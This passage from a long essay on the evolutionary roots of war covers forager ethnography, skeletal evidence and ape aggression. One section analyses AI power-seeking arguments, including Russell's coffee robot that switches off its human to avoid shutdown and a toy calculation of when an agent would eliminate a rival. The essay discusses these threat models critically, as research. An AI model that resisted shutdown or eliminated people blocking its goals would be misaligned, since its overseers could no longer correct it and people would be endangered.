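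Glowacki found a worse problem in the coding. Fry and Söderberg recorded a killing only where the ethnography described a specific one, so a chapter on raiding that gave no number of dead added nothing to their count. Their main source on the Yukaghir of Siberia describes villages that posted watchmen against raids, attackers who killed sleeping warriors, and victors who shared out captive girls. Yet the data include only one Yukaghir death, from cannibalism during a famine. The source on the Kaska of north-western Canada describes warriors taking scalps and tying up captive women. The source on the Paiute is a hundred-page study of sorcery, but it mentions armour, scalps and raids that made it dangerous for families to wander alone.

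A blank in such data should mean that the number is unknown, but Fry and Söderberg treated it as zero when they cited the societies with no recorded joint killings as evidence against war. Their rule also left out murders that an ethnographer mentioned only in passing, so it did not necessarily distort the ratio of war deaths to murders. But in many of these societies, raiding had ended decades before the ethnographer arrived. People would have remembered how raids were done better than how many died in a particular one, whereas they could name those involved in a recent murder and describe what happened. The count therefore probably understates war compared with homicide, though the published totals don't show by how much.

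### Recent foragers as models of the past

The critics also doubt that these 21 societies represent the foragers of the distant past. Bowles points out that all of them lived under at least the formal authority of a state when ethnographers described them, and states try to stop their subjects from fighting one another. The Inupiaq of Alaska fought often before the state took control, but the northern North American peoples in Fry and Söderberg's sample show almost no killing between groups.

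Glowacki adds that several of the societies were refugees or lived alongside stronger farming peoples. Some Mbuti in central Africa got 60% of their calories from farmers. The Semang of the Malay Peninsula seem to have been driven from their homes and survived by fleeing. The Mbuti and Semang are two of the three societies in which Fry and Söderberg found no killings. The third is the Micmac of eastern Canada, and the main source on them describes men who hid behind trees to ambush and scalp enemies. Even the !Kung had long dealt with farmers and herders, and Lee himself recorded that raids took place when the grandparents of the oldest living people were young.

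Fry and Söderberg answered some of these points in *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux* (2014). They deny that contact with states always makes foragers more peaceful, since the arrival of alcohol, for example, made them more violent. They also maintain that mobile foragers normally get along with their neighbours and that earlier studies chose their cases too loosely. They are right that contact can either increase or reduce violence, but each side tends to bring it up when it would explain away the other's cases. Hames lists the claim that outsiders inflated forager warfare among the tactics of the "Rousseauians", his name for the shallow rooters. The 2014 reply does not answer Glowacki, who reviewed the ethnographies ten years later. Fry still holds that war, unlike aggression, is not ancient, according to the notes to a June 2026 interview, On Humans' *The Why of War and the How of Peace,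 Part II*.

The peaceful societies are real, even if the count is flawed, but it is less clear what they imply about evolved dispositions. The Semai, another people of the Malay Peninsula famous for avoiding violence, appear to fear their more powerful neighbours. In that position, a people would be peaceful whether they had no disposition to raid or were disposed to raid only when it was safe. Distinguishing the two would require studying foragers whose neighbours were no stronger than they were.

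Glowacki looks at foragers who lived among other foragers, in Australia before colonisation, the Andaman Islands and parts of North America, and finds war in all of these places. By that standard, the Tiwi may be one of the better models in Fry and Söderberg's sample, although the study treats them as the exception. Older surveys also found war to be common. Carol Ember reported in 1978 that 90% of forager societies had war more often than "rarely or never", and in 1942 Quincy Wright found war in 92% of 216 societies. Richard Wrangham and Glowacki later looked at six regions where foragers had forager neighbours and found signs of war in each, such as ambushes or empty border zones, but gave no figures for how often people fought.

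Fry found war in only 38% of mobile forager societies, far below Ember's 90%. The two figures need not contradict each other, since the surveys covered hunter-gatherers more broadly and Fry agrees that settled and mounted foragers were warlike. Ember's figure counts against his only to the extent that her societies were mobile. Still, Glowacki's examples suggest that 38% is too low. War probably occurred at least occasionally in most of the forager societies that ethnographers described well.

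Several of Fry and Söderberg's nine reasons are also weaker than they look. Bowles compares forager bands to city gangs, which are small, change members often, and kill without anyone having formal authority to order it. In *Large-scale cooperation among foragers*, Boyd and Richerson describe mobile foragers who gathered in large numbers for communal hunts and for war. Foragers could not seize herds or granaries, but Glowacki notes that many captured women and children, and that trophies from the dead raised a man's status.

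Bowles's objection about settled foragers is the hardest for a shallow rooter to answer. Fry and Söderberg excluded settled foragers because, in their view, class distinctions arose within the last 12,500 years. Bowles replies that there are signs of hierarchy from 26,000 years ago, and that foragers occupied rich coastal sites such as Klasies River Mouth in South Africa 90,000 years ago. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, archaeologists have found interlocking logs about 476,000 years old, which may have belonged to a dwelling or only to a fishing platform. If Fry is right that settlement and plenty lead to war, and some foragers settled in rich places long before farming, then we should expect war long before farming too, and Fry may be wrong about when it began.

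### What skeletons can show

Skeletons are the most direct evidence of when war began. At Jebel Sahaba in the Nile Valley, 41 of at least 61 people have injuries, some healed and some not, which fits repeated raids better than a single battle. Two children of about four and five lay together with five stone points, and one had several unhealed wounds. Nataruk, a site in Kenya from about 10,000 years ago, looks more like a massacre. Ten of its twelve articulated skeletons have lethal injuries such as arrow wounds and crushed bone, and the positions of several bodies suggest they were tied up.

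Both groups were foragers, so war, or something very like it, came before farming in at least these two places. Both also date from the last 20,000 years, and nothing comparable is known from earlier. Shallow rooters take this lack of earlier evidence as a sign of peace, but there are very few skeletons from that time to examine. Glowacki cites a review of African human remains from the last 200,000 years that found only about a dozen informative sites. Most of the finds are teeth or bone fragments.

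Most weapon wounds also miss bone. In a study of people who died in the wars between United States troops and Native Americans, only one arrow in three had damaged the skeleton, and other work suggests one in four for stone points. Suppose that one death in ten came from war and that one such death in four marked the bones. One skeleton in forty would then carry a wound from war. The chance of finding none in 20 complete skeletons would be

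(39/40)²⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so an empty record would be the likeliest result even among people who fought regularly. With 200 complete skeletons the chance would fall below 1%, but archaeologists have nothing like that number from Africa before about 15,000 years ago.

A wound does not show who inflicted it either. Foragers usually raided by ambushing one person away from camp, and the victim's bones look the same as those of someone murdered by a relative. One worldwide collection lists 61 injured skeletons from before about 14,000 years ago. Glowacki applies Fry and Söderberg's proportions to them and suggests that 20 to 30 of these people were injured in conflict between groups. The estimate is poor, as he partly admits, because it assumes that all 61 were injured by violence rather than by falls or hunting accidents.

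Shallow rooters have a better argument in regional sequences, where signs of war appear as people settle down. Basava reviewed work from several parts of the world in 2025 and found clearer evidence of intense war among early farmers, including mass graves at several sites in Neolithic Europe. But settled people also bury their dead together and build walls, so their wars are easier to find. The pattern is reversed in the Nile Valley, where, in a study of 382 skeletons, the earlier and more thinly spread foragers had more injuries from violence than the later, more settled populations. The archaeology supports an increase in war with farming in many places, but it cannot show that there was no war before farming.

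### War and peace before farming

Because the skeletal evidence is inconclusive, some scholars argue from ancestry instead. Glowacki doubts this argument for reasons beyond the conflict between the chimpanzee and bonobo comparisons. Many specialists believe that the last common ancestor differed considerably from all its living descendants. Anyone who uses chimpanzees as a model also has to explain why the more violent eastern populations would be a better guide than the western ones. Bonobos aren't gentle enough to prove the opposite case either, since 35% of meetings between their groups at one site involved physical aggression.

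Even if we knew everything about the ancestor, we would still have to account for the millions of years since. In that time its human descendants began to walk upright, came to depend on culture and formed societies with fluid boundaries. Selection can change behaviour considerably within thousands of years, so a disposition to kill neighbours could have disappeared and evolved again, or first appeared long after the split. Glowacki therefore prefers the argument from adaptation, and applies it to cooperation as well as killing.

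Glowacki thinks small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming, and probably go back at least to the beginnings of *Homo sapiens*. His evidence for early war is the many recent foragers who raided, the injuries at late Pleistocene sites, and the conditions under which other animals kill. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but the early date is an inference that rests largely on recent foragers, many of whom Glowacki himself considers poor models of earlier people.

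The evidence for cooperation is in some ways older and firmer than the evidence for war. People were trading stone for toolmaking at least 300,000 years ago, and from about 50,000 years ago ostrich-eggshell beads moved across more than 3,000 kilometres of southern Africa. Recent foragers also had ways of ending wars. In the Andaman Islands, the side that had committed the last offence hosted its enemies. The visitors acted out their anger, then everyone wept together and exchanged weapons. Among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, each side shot blunted arrows at the other before they resumed friendly relations.

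Among scholars who accept that war is old, part of the debate is now about how old peace is. In *The evolution of peace* (2024), Glowacki argues that groups cooperated from early on but that the conditions for lasting peace arose only within the last 100,000 years. Kissel (2024), in a published commentary, dates the capacities for both peace and war earlier than that. Hames thinks humans may have inherited war from an ancestor shared with chimpanzees, and that the ability of bands to live peacefully beside their neighbours is newer.

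Fry and Söderberg fear that belief in ancient war will encourage people to arm and give up on negotiation. Most scholars who think war is ancient reject that conclusion. Wrangham, for example, believes that people can live at peace for long periods if would-be attackers have little chance of winning without losses.

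## The dispute over whether machines would want power

Writers on AI use animals as evidence on both sides of the dispute, and each argument assumes something about why animals fight. Some say that machines will not want power because they never went through the evolution that made people and other apes want it. Others answer that an agent can have reason to take power without wanting it for its own sake, or that the spread of empires and bacteria shows how useful power is. Still others point out that most species leave one another alone.

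### Dominance as a legacy of evolution

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the case against power-hungry machines in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They think people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors to gain rank and leave offspring, so the two came to seem inseparable. But they compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal to win fights without making it want to rule. Their reasoning has three premises:

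1. Animals that seek dominance do so from a drive that natural selection gave them.
2. Intelligence alone does not create this drive.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So AI systems will have no drive for dominance unless someone gives them one.

The conclusion that machines will lack the drive also assumes that training cannot produce it by accident. Zador and LeCun go further and say that machines will not try to take over, which follows only if an agent without the drive would have no other reason to take power.

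Zador and LeCun compare animals that compete for dominance with animals that don't. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear ranks, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, so Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone does not determine whether an animal seeks dominance. They suggest that dominance goes with testosterone instead. The elephants fit another explanation just as well, in which animals compete for rank when it benefits them and testosterone is only the mechanism through which selection produced this behavior in males. That explanation is less comforting, since a machine has no testosterone but could well be in a situation where power is useful.

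The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and jokes that we already know of an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect, namely women. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the joke with approval, but adds in a footnote that women, too, want to survive and will not let others tamper with their goals. The footnote matters more than the joke, because people who fear that machines would seek power are worried about survival and resistance to interference. An animal can also benefit from conquest without taking much part in it. Male chimpanzees do most of the killing, but the females of the Ngogo community gave birth more often after it took its neighbours' land.

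The joke appears in Boudry (2026), *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, a March 2026 essay that Human Progress also published. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Boudry thinks audiences accept HAL's fear of death because, until recently, every agent with goals that anyone had met was a product of natural selection, and such creatures need to stay alive to achieve almost anything else. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) likewise holds that such stories reveal more about people than about language models.

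Boudry assumes more about animals than Zador and LeCun do. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) calls natural selection a brutally competitive process that tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, but selection also produced the female elephants. He needs only the narrower claim that selection favours self-preservation for his argument about HAL, and few people would deny that claim. He accepts that machines could acquire the same traits if they bred and competed without human control. But in *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) reject AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that commercial competition already has this effect. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals.

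This does not fit well with the shallow-roots view of war. If Fry and Ferguson are right, people with no special drive for conquest became conquerors because circumstances rewarded it. Those people still had evolved desires for things such as food and status, so their case does not apply directly to machines, but it does weaken the assumption that domination requires a drive for dominance.

### The coffee robot

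Stephen Omohundro and the computer scientist Stuart Russell think an agent can seek power without such a drive. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot and predicted that it would resist shutdown and gather resources unless its designers took special precautions. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. He defended this argument on Facebook in 2019, when LeCun posted the *Scientific American* essay there. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange.

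Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions move it between states with fixed probabilities and some states carry a reward. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch the agent off first, but the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell observed that the best policy is always to press the button, however unlikely the human is to switch the agent off. The agent has no hatred and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

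Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the human will switch the robot off before delivery with probability q, and pressing the button costs the robot c. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 1 − q. If it presses, it gets 1 − c. It therefore presses when

q > c.

Russell's model sets c at zero, so any risk at all is enough to make the robot press the button. Zador's and LeCun's replies mostly give reasons to think c would be higher. Zador pointed out that people might retaliate, or build robots solely to protect people from other robots. LeCun said that designers would write safeguards into the objective, just as carmakers fit brakes. If q is 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button is enough to stop the robot from pressing it.

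Russell answered that he had only said what was optimal in the model as he defined it, and he is clearly right about that. Whether real robots would behave this way depends on c. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field and leave people alone. He thereby conceded that the robot would protect itself, though not that it would harm people. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

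The general argument, which extends from survival to resources, runs like this:

1. An agent chooses whatever it expects will best achieve a fixed goal.
2. Staying in operation and having more resources make the goal more likely.
3. The agent knows how to secure them, and judged by its goal the benefit exceeds the cost.
4. So the agent will secure them, even if it does not value survival or power for their own sake.

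LeCun introduced animals into the dispute as a counterexample. He argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. This would be good evidence if orangutans had much to gain from dominating one another. But an animal that lives mostly alone may gain very little from high rank. In that case premise 3 fails, and Russell would not expect the animal to seek dominance. A better counterexample would be an animal that stood to gain from dominance, was clever enough to see this, and still did not seek it.

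Much of the exchange was about whether designers can be trusted to get c right. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a machine able to kill people without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many such caveats to list, and that businesses want to profit from AI before it is safe. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, once the bad effects became clear. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, which LeCun had said only a fool would do. The story supports both of them, because Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it, but a machine that resisted interference would prevent such a correction.

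Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1% risk.

LeCun also objected that hardly any AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems to meet an objective, and the finished systems did their task without reference to that objective. This objection counts against Russell's claim that Omohundro's argument covers nearly all present-day AI. It is less reassuring about later agents that plan and act over many steps, whether or not they pursue the objective they were trained on.

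### Goals with an off switch

Boudry disputes the premise of a fixed goal. A chess program "wants" to win only within a game, he says, and no program resists a reboot even when it is about to deliver checkmate. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he adds that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. This shows that skill can increase without producing a wish to survive. But it is weak evidence about Omohundro's chess robot, because the robot could act outside the game, while an ordinary chess program has no move that affects its power supply.

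For more capable systems, Boudry recommends goals that apply "only while you are running" and remain subject to further instructions. The first condition does not remove the incentive to avoid being switched off. Suppose a robot serves one cup an hour and earns a reward of 1 for each cup it serves while running. It earns 3 if someone switches it off after three hours and 10 if it runs for ten, so it still has a reason to keep running. Preventing it from resisting shutdown would therefore depend entirely on its obedience to further instructions.

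Boudry also proposes a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. In the coffee model, pressing the button would then be worth nothing, while leaving it alone would still be worth 1 − q, so a robot that pursued reward would leave it alone. The rule works as long as somebody can recognise every form of resistance, including concealment, and training produces a robot whose goals reflect the rule. Boudry is right that designers can choose goals that give a machine much less reason to protect itself, but this is harder than he makes it sound.

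*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026), a forum essay from October, raises a different objection, that writers have defined instrumental convergence too vaguely for it to predict much. The objection doesn't apply to the coffee model, because its assumptions are explicit, but it is harder to answer for claims about what an agent with "almost any" goal would have reason to do in the real world.

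The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts less weight on the argument than Omohundro does. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) makes it one step in a longer case about the risk of catastrophe by 2070. Other steps are that people will be able to build powerful agents, will have strong incentives to do so, and will find it much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. He put that risk at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

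### Drives and means

Zador and LeCun conclude that machines will not want dominance for its own sake, while Russell concludes that a machine may have reason to take power as a means to some other goal. Both can be true of the same machine. The coffee robot, for example, has nothing resembling ambition, yet it presses the button whenever q exceeds c.

The two sides partly talked past each other because both used the language of instinct. Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that a machine will have "self-preservation even if you don't program it in". LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and you can then turn it off. He was right that self-preservation as a means, unlike a drive, ends when the task does. That is reassuring for a robot that fetches one cup, but much less so for one that has to keep an office supplied indefinitely. LeCun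 answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. This is a claim about designers, so evidence about elephants or orangutans doesn't bear on it.

Boudry also conflates the two questions. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a version of his essay on brooms, objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about the link between thinking and motivation. But Russell's robot has a motive from the start, and the argument adds only reasoning about how to satisfy it. A defender of the HAL essay wrote on Human Progress's newsletter that current models behave too inconsistently to have a lasting urge to survive. Someone replied that the models have no such drive and do not need one.

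### Gorillas, kings and bacteria

Russell does use animals in another argument, the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people but live at our mercy because we are more intelligent, and we might be at the mercy of smarter machines in the same way. Boudry objects that such comparisons, including a popular one with the European conquest of the Americas, bring in the motives of evolved creatures along with their intelligence. He is right about the conquest, but the gorilla comparison suits Russell's purpose better because it assumes no drive for dominance. People who clear a forest for timber or farmland need not want to rule the gorillas in it. The comparison does assume that the more capable party wants something the other depends on, so it illustrates what a difference in ability can do but doesn't show that a machine would want our land.

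Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect, appealed more directly to evolved systems in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He commented that a whole body of work shows that evolved systems are often power-seeking. When Carlsmith asked what he had in mind, Holtman mentioned Omohundro but said he was mainly thinking of the extensive literature on kings and empires. He added that bacteria, plants and other organisms tend to expand until they have consumed all available resources, unless something such as predators holds them back.

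Bacteria are weak evidence for Omohundro's thesis. They make no plans, and they spread because lineages that spread left more copies. This shows that growth helps reproduction in many environments, but not that it helps with any other goal. Kings are somewhat better evidence. They have used armies and taxes to build temples, spread religions and enrich their families, so power served several goals, though all human ones. Kings are also an unrepresentative sample, since many had to fight for the throne, and people who want power for its own sake are more likely to do that.

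Holtman thought Carlsmith was too pessimistic in treating an AI agent as a black box that evolves, when people can design it. On Holtman's view, the behavior of kings and bacteria is evidence about machines only to the extent that making a machine resembles evolution. His examples of designs were systems that imitate what humans do and his own safety interlock, which limits an agent's power, though he admitted that all such designs can fail. Carlsmith replied that people may struggle to understand a system much more sophisticated than themselves even if they designed it.

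In the same discussion, the AI researcher Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking Thorstad disputes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, made a comparison more relevant to Omohundro's thesis. Neural networks trained to recognise images often develop edge detectors, as does the visual cortex. Turner predicted that if researchers kept the images the same but changed what the network had to label, edge detectors would still help with most of the labelling tasks. Such an experiment would vary the goal, which is not possible with bacteria. Turner described these thoughts as very rough, and edge detection is very different from power over people.

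### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Kiel Brennan-Marquez draws a more hopeful lesson from biology in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's and goals that differ from ours. Brennan-Marquez grants that it might be very powerful but expects it to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

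Brennan-Marquez's examples of cooperation include gelada monkeys in Ethiopia, which let wolves walk among their young without being attacked. The monkeys help the wolves find rodents, and the wolves probably keep other predators away. People could wipe out bees but need them to pollinate crops. Jellyfish and people can hurt each other, but swimmers usually just move away. Most people never think about plankton. Brennan-Marquez argues that relations like these vastly outnumber cases in which one species subjugates or destroys another. He thinks greater ability would not change the odds, because it makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as killing.

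Most of the pairs of species Brennan-Marquez counts want nothing from each other, so their peace is weak evidence about a machine that wants land or electricity that people are using. The record is worse where a stronger species does want what a weaker one has. Boudry, who also doubts that AI will destroy us, notes that our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene. Brennan-Marquez himself says that people have harmed rainforest species through indifference, and that an AGI set on making the Earth a perfect sphere might doom civilisation without any hostility. Neighbouring chimpanzee communities nearly always part without a death, yet the Ngogo community expanded into land where its males had killed, so a long run of peaceful meetings is a poor guide to what happens when one side can attack safely.

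His point about ability is better, and a little arithmetic shows how far it goes. Suppose that avoiding a rival costs an agent a in every period, while eliminating the rival costs E once. If the agent discounts later costs by the factor γ used earlier for rewards, avoiding the rival for ever costs

a + γa + γ²a + … = a/(1 − γ),

so elimination is cheaper when E < a/(1 − γ). If greater ability cuts both a and E to a tenth, the comparison comes out as before, just as Brennan-Marquez says. But the agent's patience also matters. Let a be 1 and E be 50. An agent with γ at 0.9 faces a total cost of 10 for avoidance and will keep out of the way. With γ at 0.99 the cost is 100, and elimination becomes the cheaper course. These figures are invented, and they leave out anything the agent could gain from cooperation, which would count in favour of peace. They do show that a preference for avoidance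 among animals, which rarely plan far ahead, need not hold for an agent that does.

A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* reaches a similar conclusion from social science. Models of war between people, firms and countries usually predict a settlement rather than war, because fighting destroys things that the parties could have divided. The commenter thinks these models still apply when the parties differ greatly in power and have little in common. A settlement can still be very bad for the weaker party, whose share depends on how much harm it could do by fighting. A lone chimpanzee facing eight males has nothing to bargain with, unlike Kelly's hidden hunter, who could kill an intruder.

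### Kindness as an accident

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods, think human kindness depended on an unusual history. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as models. In doing so they came to share some of the feelings they were modeling, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Friendship began with the need for allies, then blurred with family affection and romantic love into a general goodwill. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it cannot use this method and has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

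Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might calculate how closely they were related and form alliances on explicit terms, without ever feeling kinship towards strangers. Concern for outsiders also depends on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christian universalism with a large part in ending most slavery, and doubt that every course of history would have led people to end it. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders.

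They also agree with Omohundro that nearly any superintelligence would seek resources, which makes kindness an accident but not resource-seeking. This distinction depends on Omohundro's argument, because *Human Values Are Contingent* defends only the claim about kindness. Without his argument, the distinction would look like special pleading, since evolution gave people greed and a love of rank as well as sympathy, and the story about primate politics makes greed and love of rank look just as accidental. Human greed may well be an accident, but a machine without greed could still work out that more computers would help it, whereas it could not work out in the same way that it should care about a stranger's pain.

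Cooperation complicates this, because it is also useful as a means. The calculating aliens form alliances without any kindness, and a machine might do the same with people. But resources stay useful whatever other agents do, while cooperation is useful only as long as the others have something to offer or can punish betrayal. How much this difference matters depends on how much stronger the machine is than people. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments assume AI systems could take over the world easily, and that without this assumption an agent faces harder trade-offs. The asymmetry is convincing for a machine that people cannot stop and that needs nothing from them. But a machine that still relies on people to run its power stations would have good reason to keep its agreements, at least until it could run the stations itself.

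## How far aggression and dominance change with conditions

Animals may respond to what they stand to gain or lose, as a machine does if it keeps its agreements only while it needs people, even if animals do so through evolved reactions rather than reasoning. If so, the same species should be violent in some conditions and peaceful in others, and calling chimpanzees warlike or bonobos peaceful would describe their circumstances as much as their nature. Comparisons between apes, and between human populations, show that aggression changes a great deal with conditions, but it is much less clear from them whether the underlying disposition changes too.

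### The Hawk–Dove game

Biologists often approach this question with the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price developed in the 1970s. Two animals want the same thing, which is worth V to either of them. An animal playing Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or gets hurt. An animal playing Dove gives way if the other attacks. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes everything, while two Doves share and get V/2 each. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. With V at 2 and C at 10, the payoffs are:

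| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---:|---:|
| A Hawk gets | −4 | 2 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

In a population of Doves, a lone Hawk gets 2 where the others get 1, so Hawks spread. In a population of Hawks, a lone Dove gets 0 where the others lose 4, so Doves spread. The population settles where both do equally well. If h is the share of Hawks, that happens when

h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2,

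which simplifies to h = V/C. Here h is 0.2. Two Hawks meet in only 4% of encounters, and every animal averages 0.8.

If C drops to 1, a Hawk gets 0.5 against another Hawk, where a Dove would get nothing, and it still does better against Doves than a Dove would. Everyone therefore fights, as they do whenever V is at least as large as C. The average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though each injury does a tenth of the harm. So the game predicts that animals will fight less often when fighting is more dangerous.

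The formula gives the share of fighters but does not determine how each animal behaves. A share of one in five could mean that a fifth of the animals always fight, or that every animal fights a fifth of the time. The animals might also follow a conditional strategy, such as "fight where injuries are light", and so fight constantly in one place and seldom in another. Their behaviour would then vary while their disposition, the rule that connects conditions to behaviour, stayed the same. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to watch the same animals in different conditions, or different animals in the same conditions.

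The game also assumes that the two rivals are evenly matched, an assumption that fails when eight male chimpanzees meet a lone stranger. A species could therefore have few fights among companions and many killings of neighbours, or the reverse.

### Why chimpanzees and bonobos might differ

Bonobos live only south of the Congo River, which separates them from chimpanzees. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) review the usual explanations for why the two behave differently in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*. Most start with food, which is abundant and evenly spread in bonobo forests but patchier where chimpanzees live.

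*Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* explains how food could have such large effects. Where fruit is plentiful all year, females can stay together instead of searching for it alone. Well-fed females are also fertile more often and for longer, so fewer males compete for each fertile female, and males have more trouble keeping rivals away from her. Females can then choose less aggressive males and join forces against the more aggressive ones.

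Another explanation is that bonobos, unlike some chimpanzees, have no gorillas to compete with for food. But the chimpanzees of Gombe and Ngogo also live without gorillas, and they still kill one another. If gorillas matter, it is probably because they shaped the conditions in which the two species evolved.

Brian Hare, Richard Wrangham and a colleague proposed the self-domestication hypothesis, an evolutionary explanation for why bonobos became less aggressive. It holds that aggressive males left fewer offspring, partly because females preferred gentler ones. Over many generations, this selection had effects like those of breeding dogs from wolves. Bonobos became less aggressive and acquired other traits common in domesticated animals, such as juvenile features that last into adulthood.

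Food could explain the difference between bonobos and chimpanzees in two ways. If food affects living apes' behaviour directly, bonobos should behave more like chimpanzees when food is scarce. If food instead changed which traits natural selection favoured, bonobos should stay different for many generations, even if their food supply changes.

Chimpanzees and bonobos provide only one comparison, and they differ in food, competitors, predators and female fertility, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Researchers can sometimes rule out an explanation. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees*, a genetic study, found that patterns of kinship among males do not explain why male bonobos are less hostile to other groups. It suggests instead that male bonobos have enough fertile females in their own group, and that groups which feed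 together have less need to defend a territory.

Comparisons within one species avoid some of these difficulties. Western chimpanzees kill less often than eastern ones. At Taï, a western site, females also spend more time with other adults, possibly because food is more plentiful. That fits the food explanation. But western and eastern chimpanzees are different subspecies, and Glowacki notes that biology, ecology or the number of males could each explain why western chimpanzees kill less.

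### Fighting within groups

Zoos feed both chimpanzees and bonobos well, so comparing them there removes much of the difference in food. Bryon and colleagues used observation records of 101 chimpanzees in nine groups and 88 bonobos in 13 groups at 16 European sites. They counted 3,243 aggressive acts by one ape against another, from charges to bites, among animals at least seven years old.

Bonobos and chimpanzees showed no clear difference in overall aggression, or in aggression involving physical contact. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from bonobos being about half as aggressive as chimpanzees to more than twice as aggressive. The species differed more clearly in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were nearly six times as aggressive as female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive and mainly attacked males.

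Aggression varied more between groups of the same species than between the two species. The estimates imply that the most aggressive bonobo group was about eight times as aggressive as the least aggressive one. Two of the three most aggressive groups in the study were bonobo groups, as were two of the three least aggressive. Some of this variation may come from individual temperament, since many groups were small and one had only three members old enough to be included.

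These results are evidence against the idea that chimpanzees are much quicker than bonobos to fight their companions in all circumstances, but they do not show that the two species have the same disposition. Suppose chimpanzees fight ten times a day when food is short and four times when it is plentiful, while bonobos fight four times a day in both conditions. A study of well-fed apes would find no difference between the species, even though food shortages make chimpanzees fight more and have no such effect on bonobos.

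Zoos also can't test how apes treat their neighbours, because a zoo group has none it can raid. The primatologist Takeshi Furuichi makes this point in Mongabay's *In zoos, peaceful bonobos are just as aggressive as chimps, study suggests* (2026). A main reason chimpanzees are thought to be more aggressive than bonobos is that male chimpanzees attack other groups, sometimes fatally. Zoos remove the food shortages of the wild, but they also remove the lone strangers and contested borders that seem to trigger these attacks.

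Studies of wild apes include those conditions, but they usually cover only a few communities. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, compared 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo with 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe. Observers followed one male at a time and recorded every aggressive act he committed or received. They followed bonobos for 2,047 hours and chimpanzees for 7,309, which gives these rates:

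| Aggressive acts per 100 hours | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---:|---:|
| By the followed male against males | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| By other males against him | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| By the followed male against females | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| By females against him | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 25.5 | 8.9 |

Overall, the bonobos showed 2.8 times as much aggression as the chimpanzees, and three times as much when the team counted only aggression involving physical contact. Much as in zoos, male chimpanzees attacked females more often, and female bonobos attacked males more often.

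Shibata and Furuichi (2024), in *Comparative analysis of intragroup intermale relationships*, instead found similar overall rates of aggression in bonobos at Wamba, also in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda. But the adult male bonobos never fought one another physically, and most of their aggression was between the sons of the two highest-ranking females.

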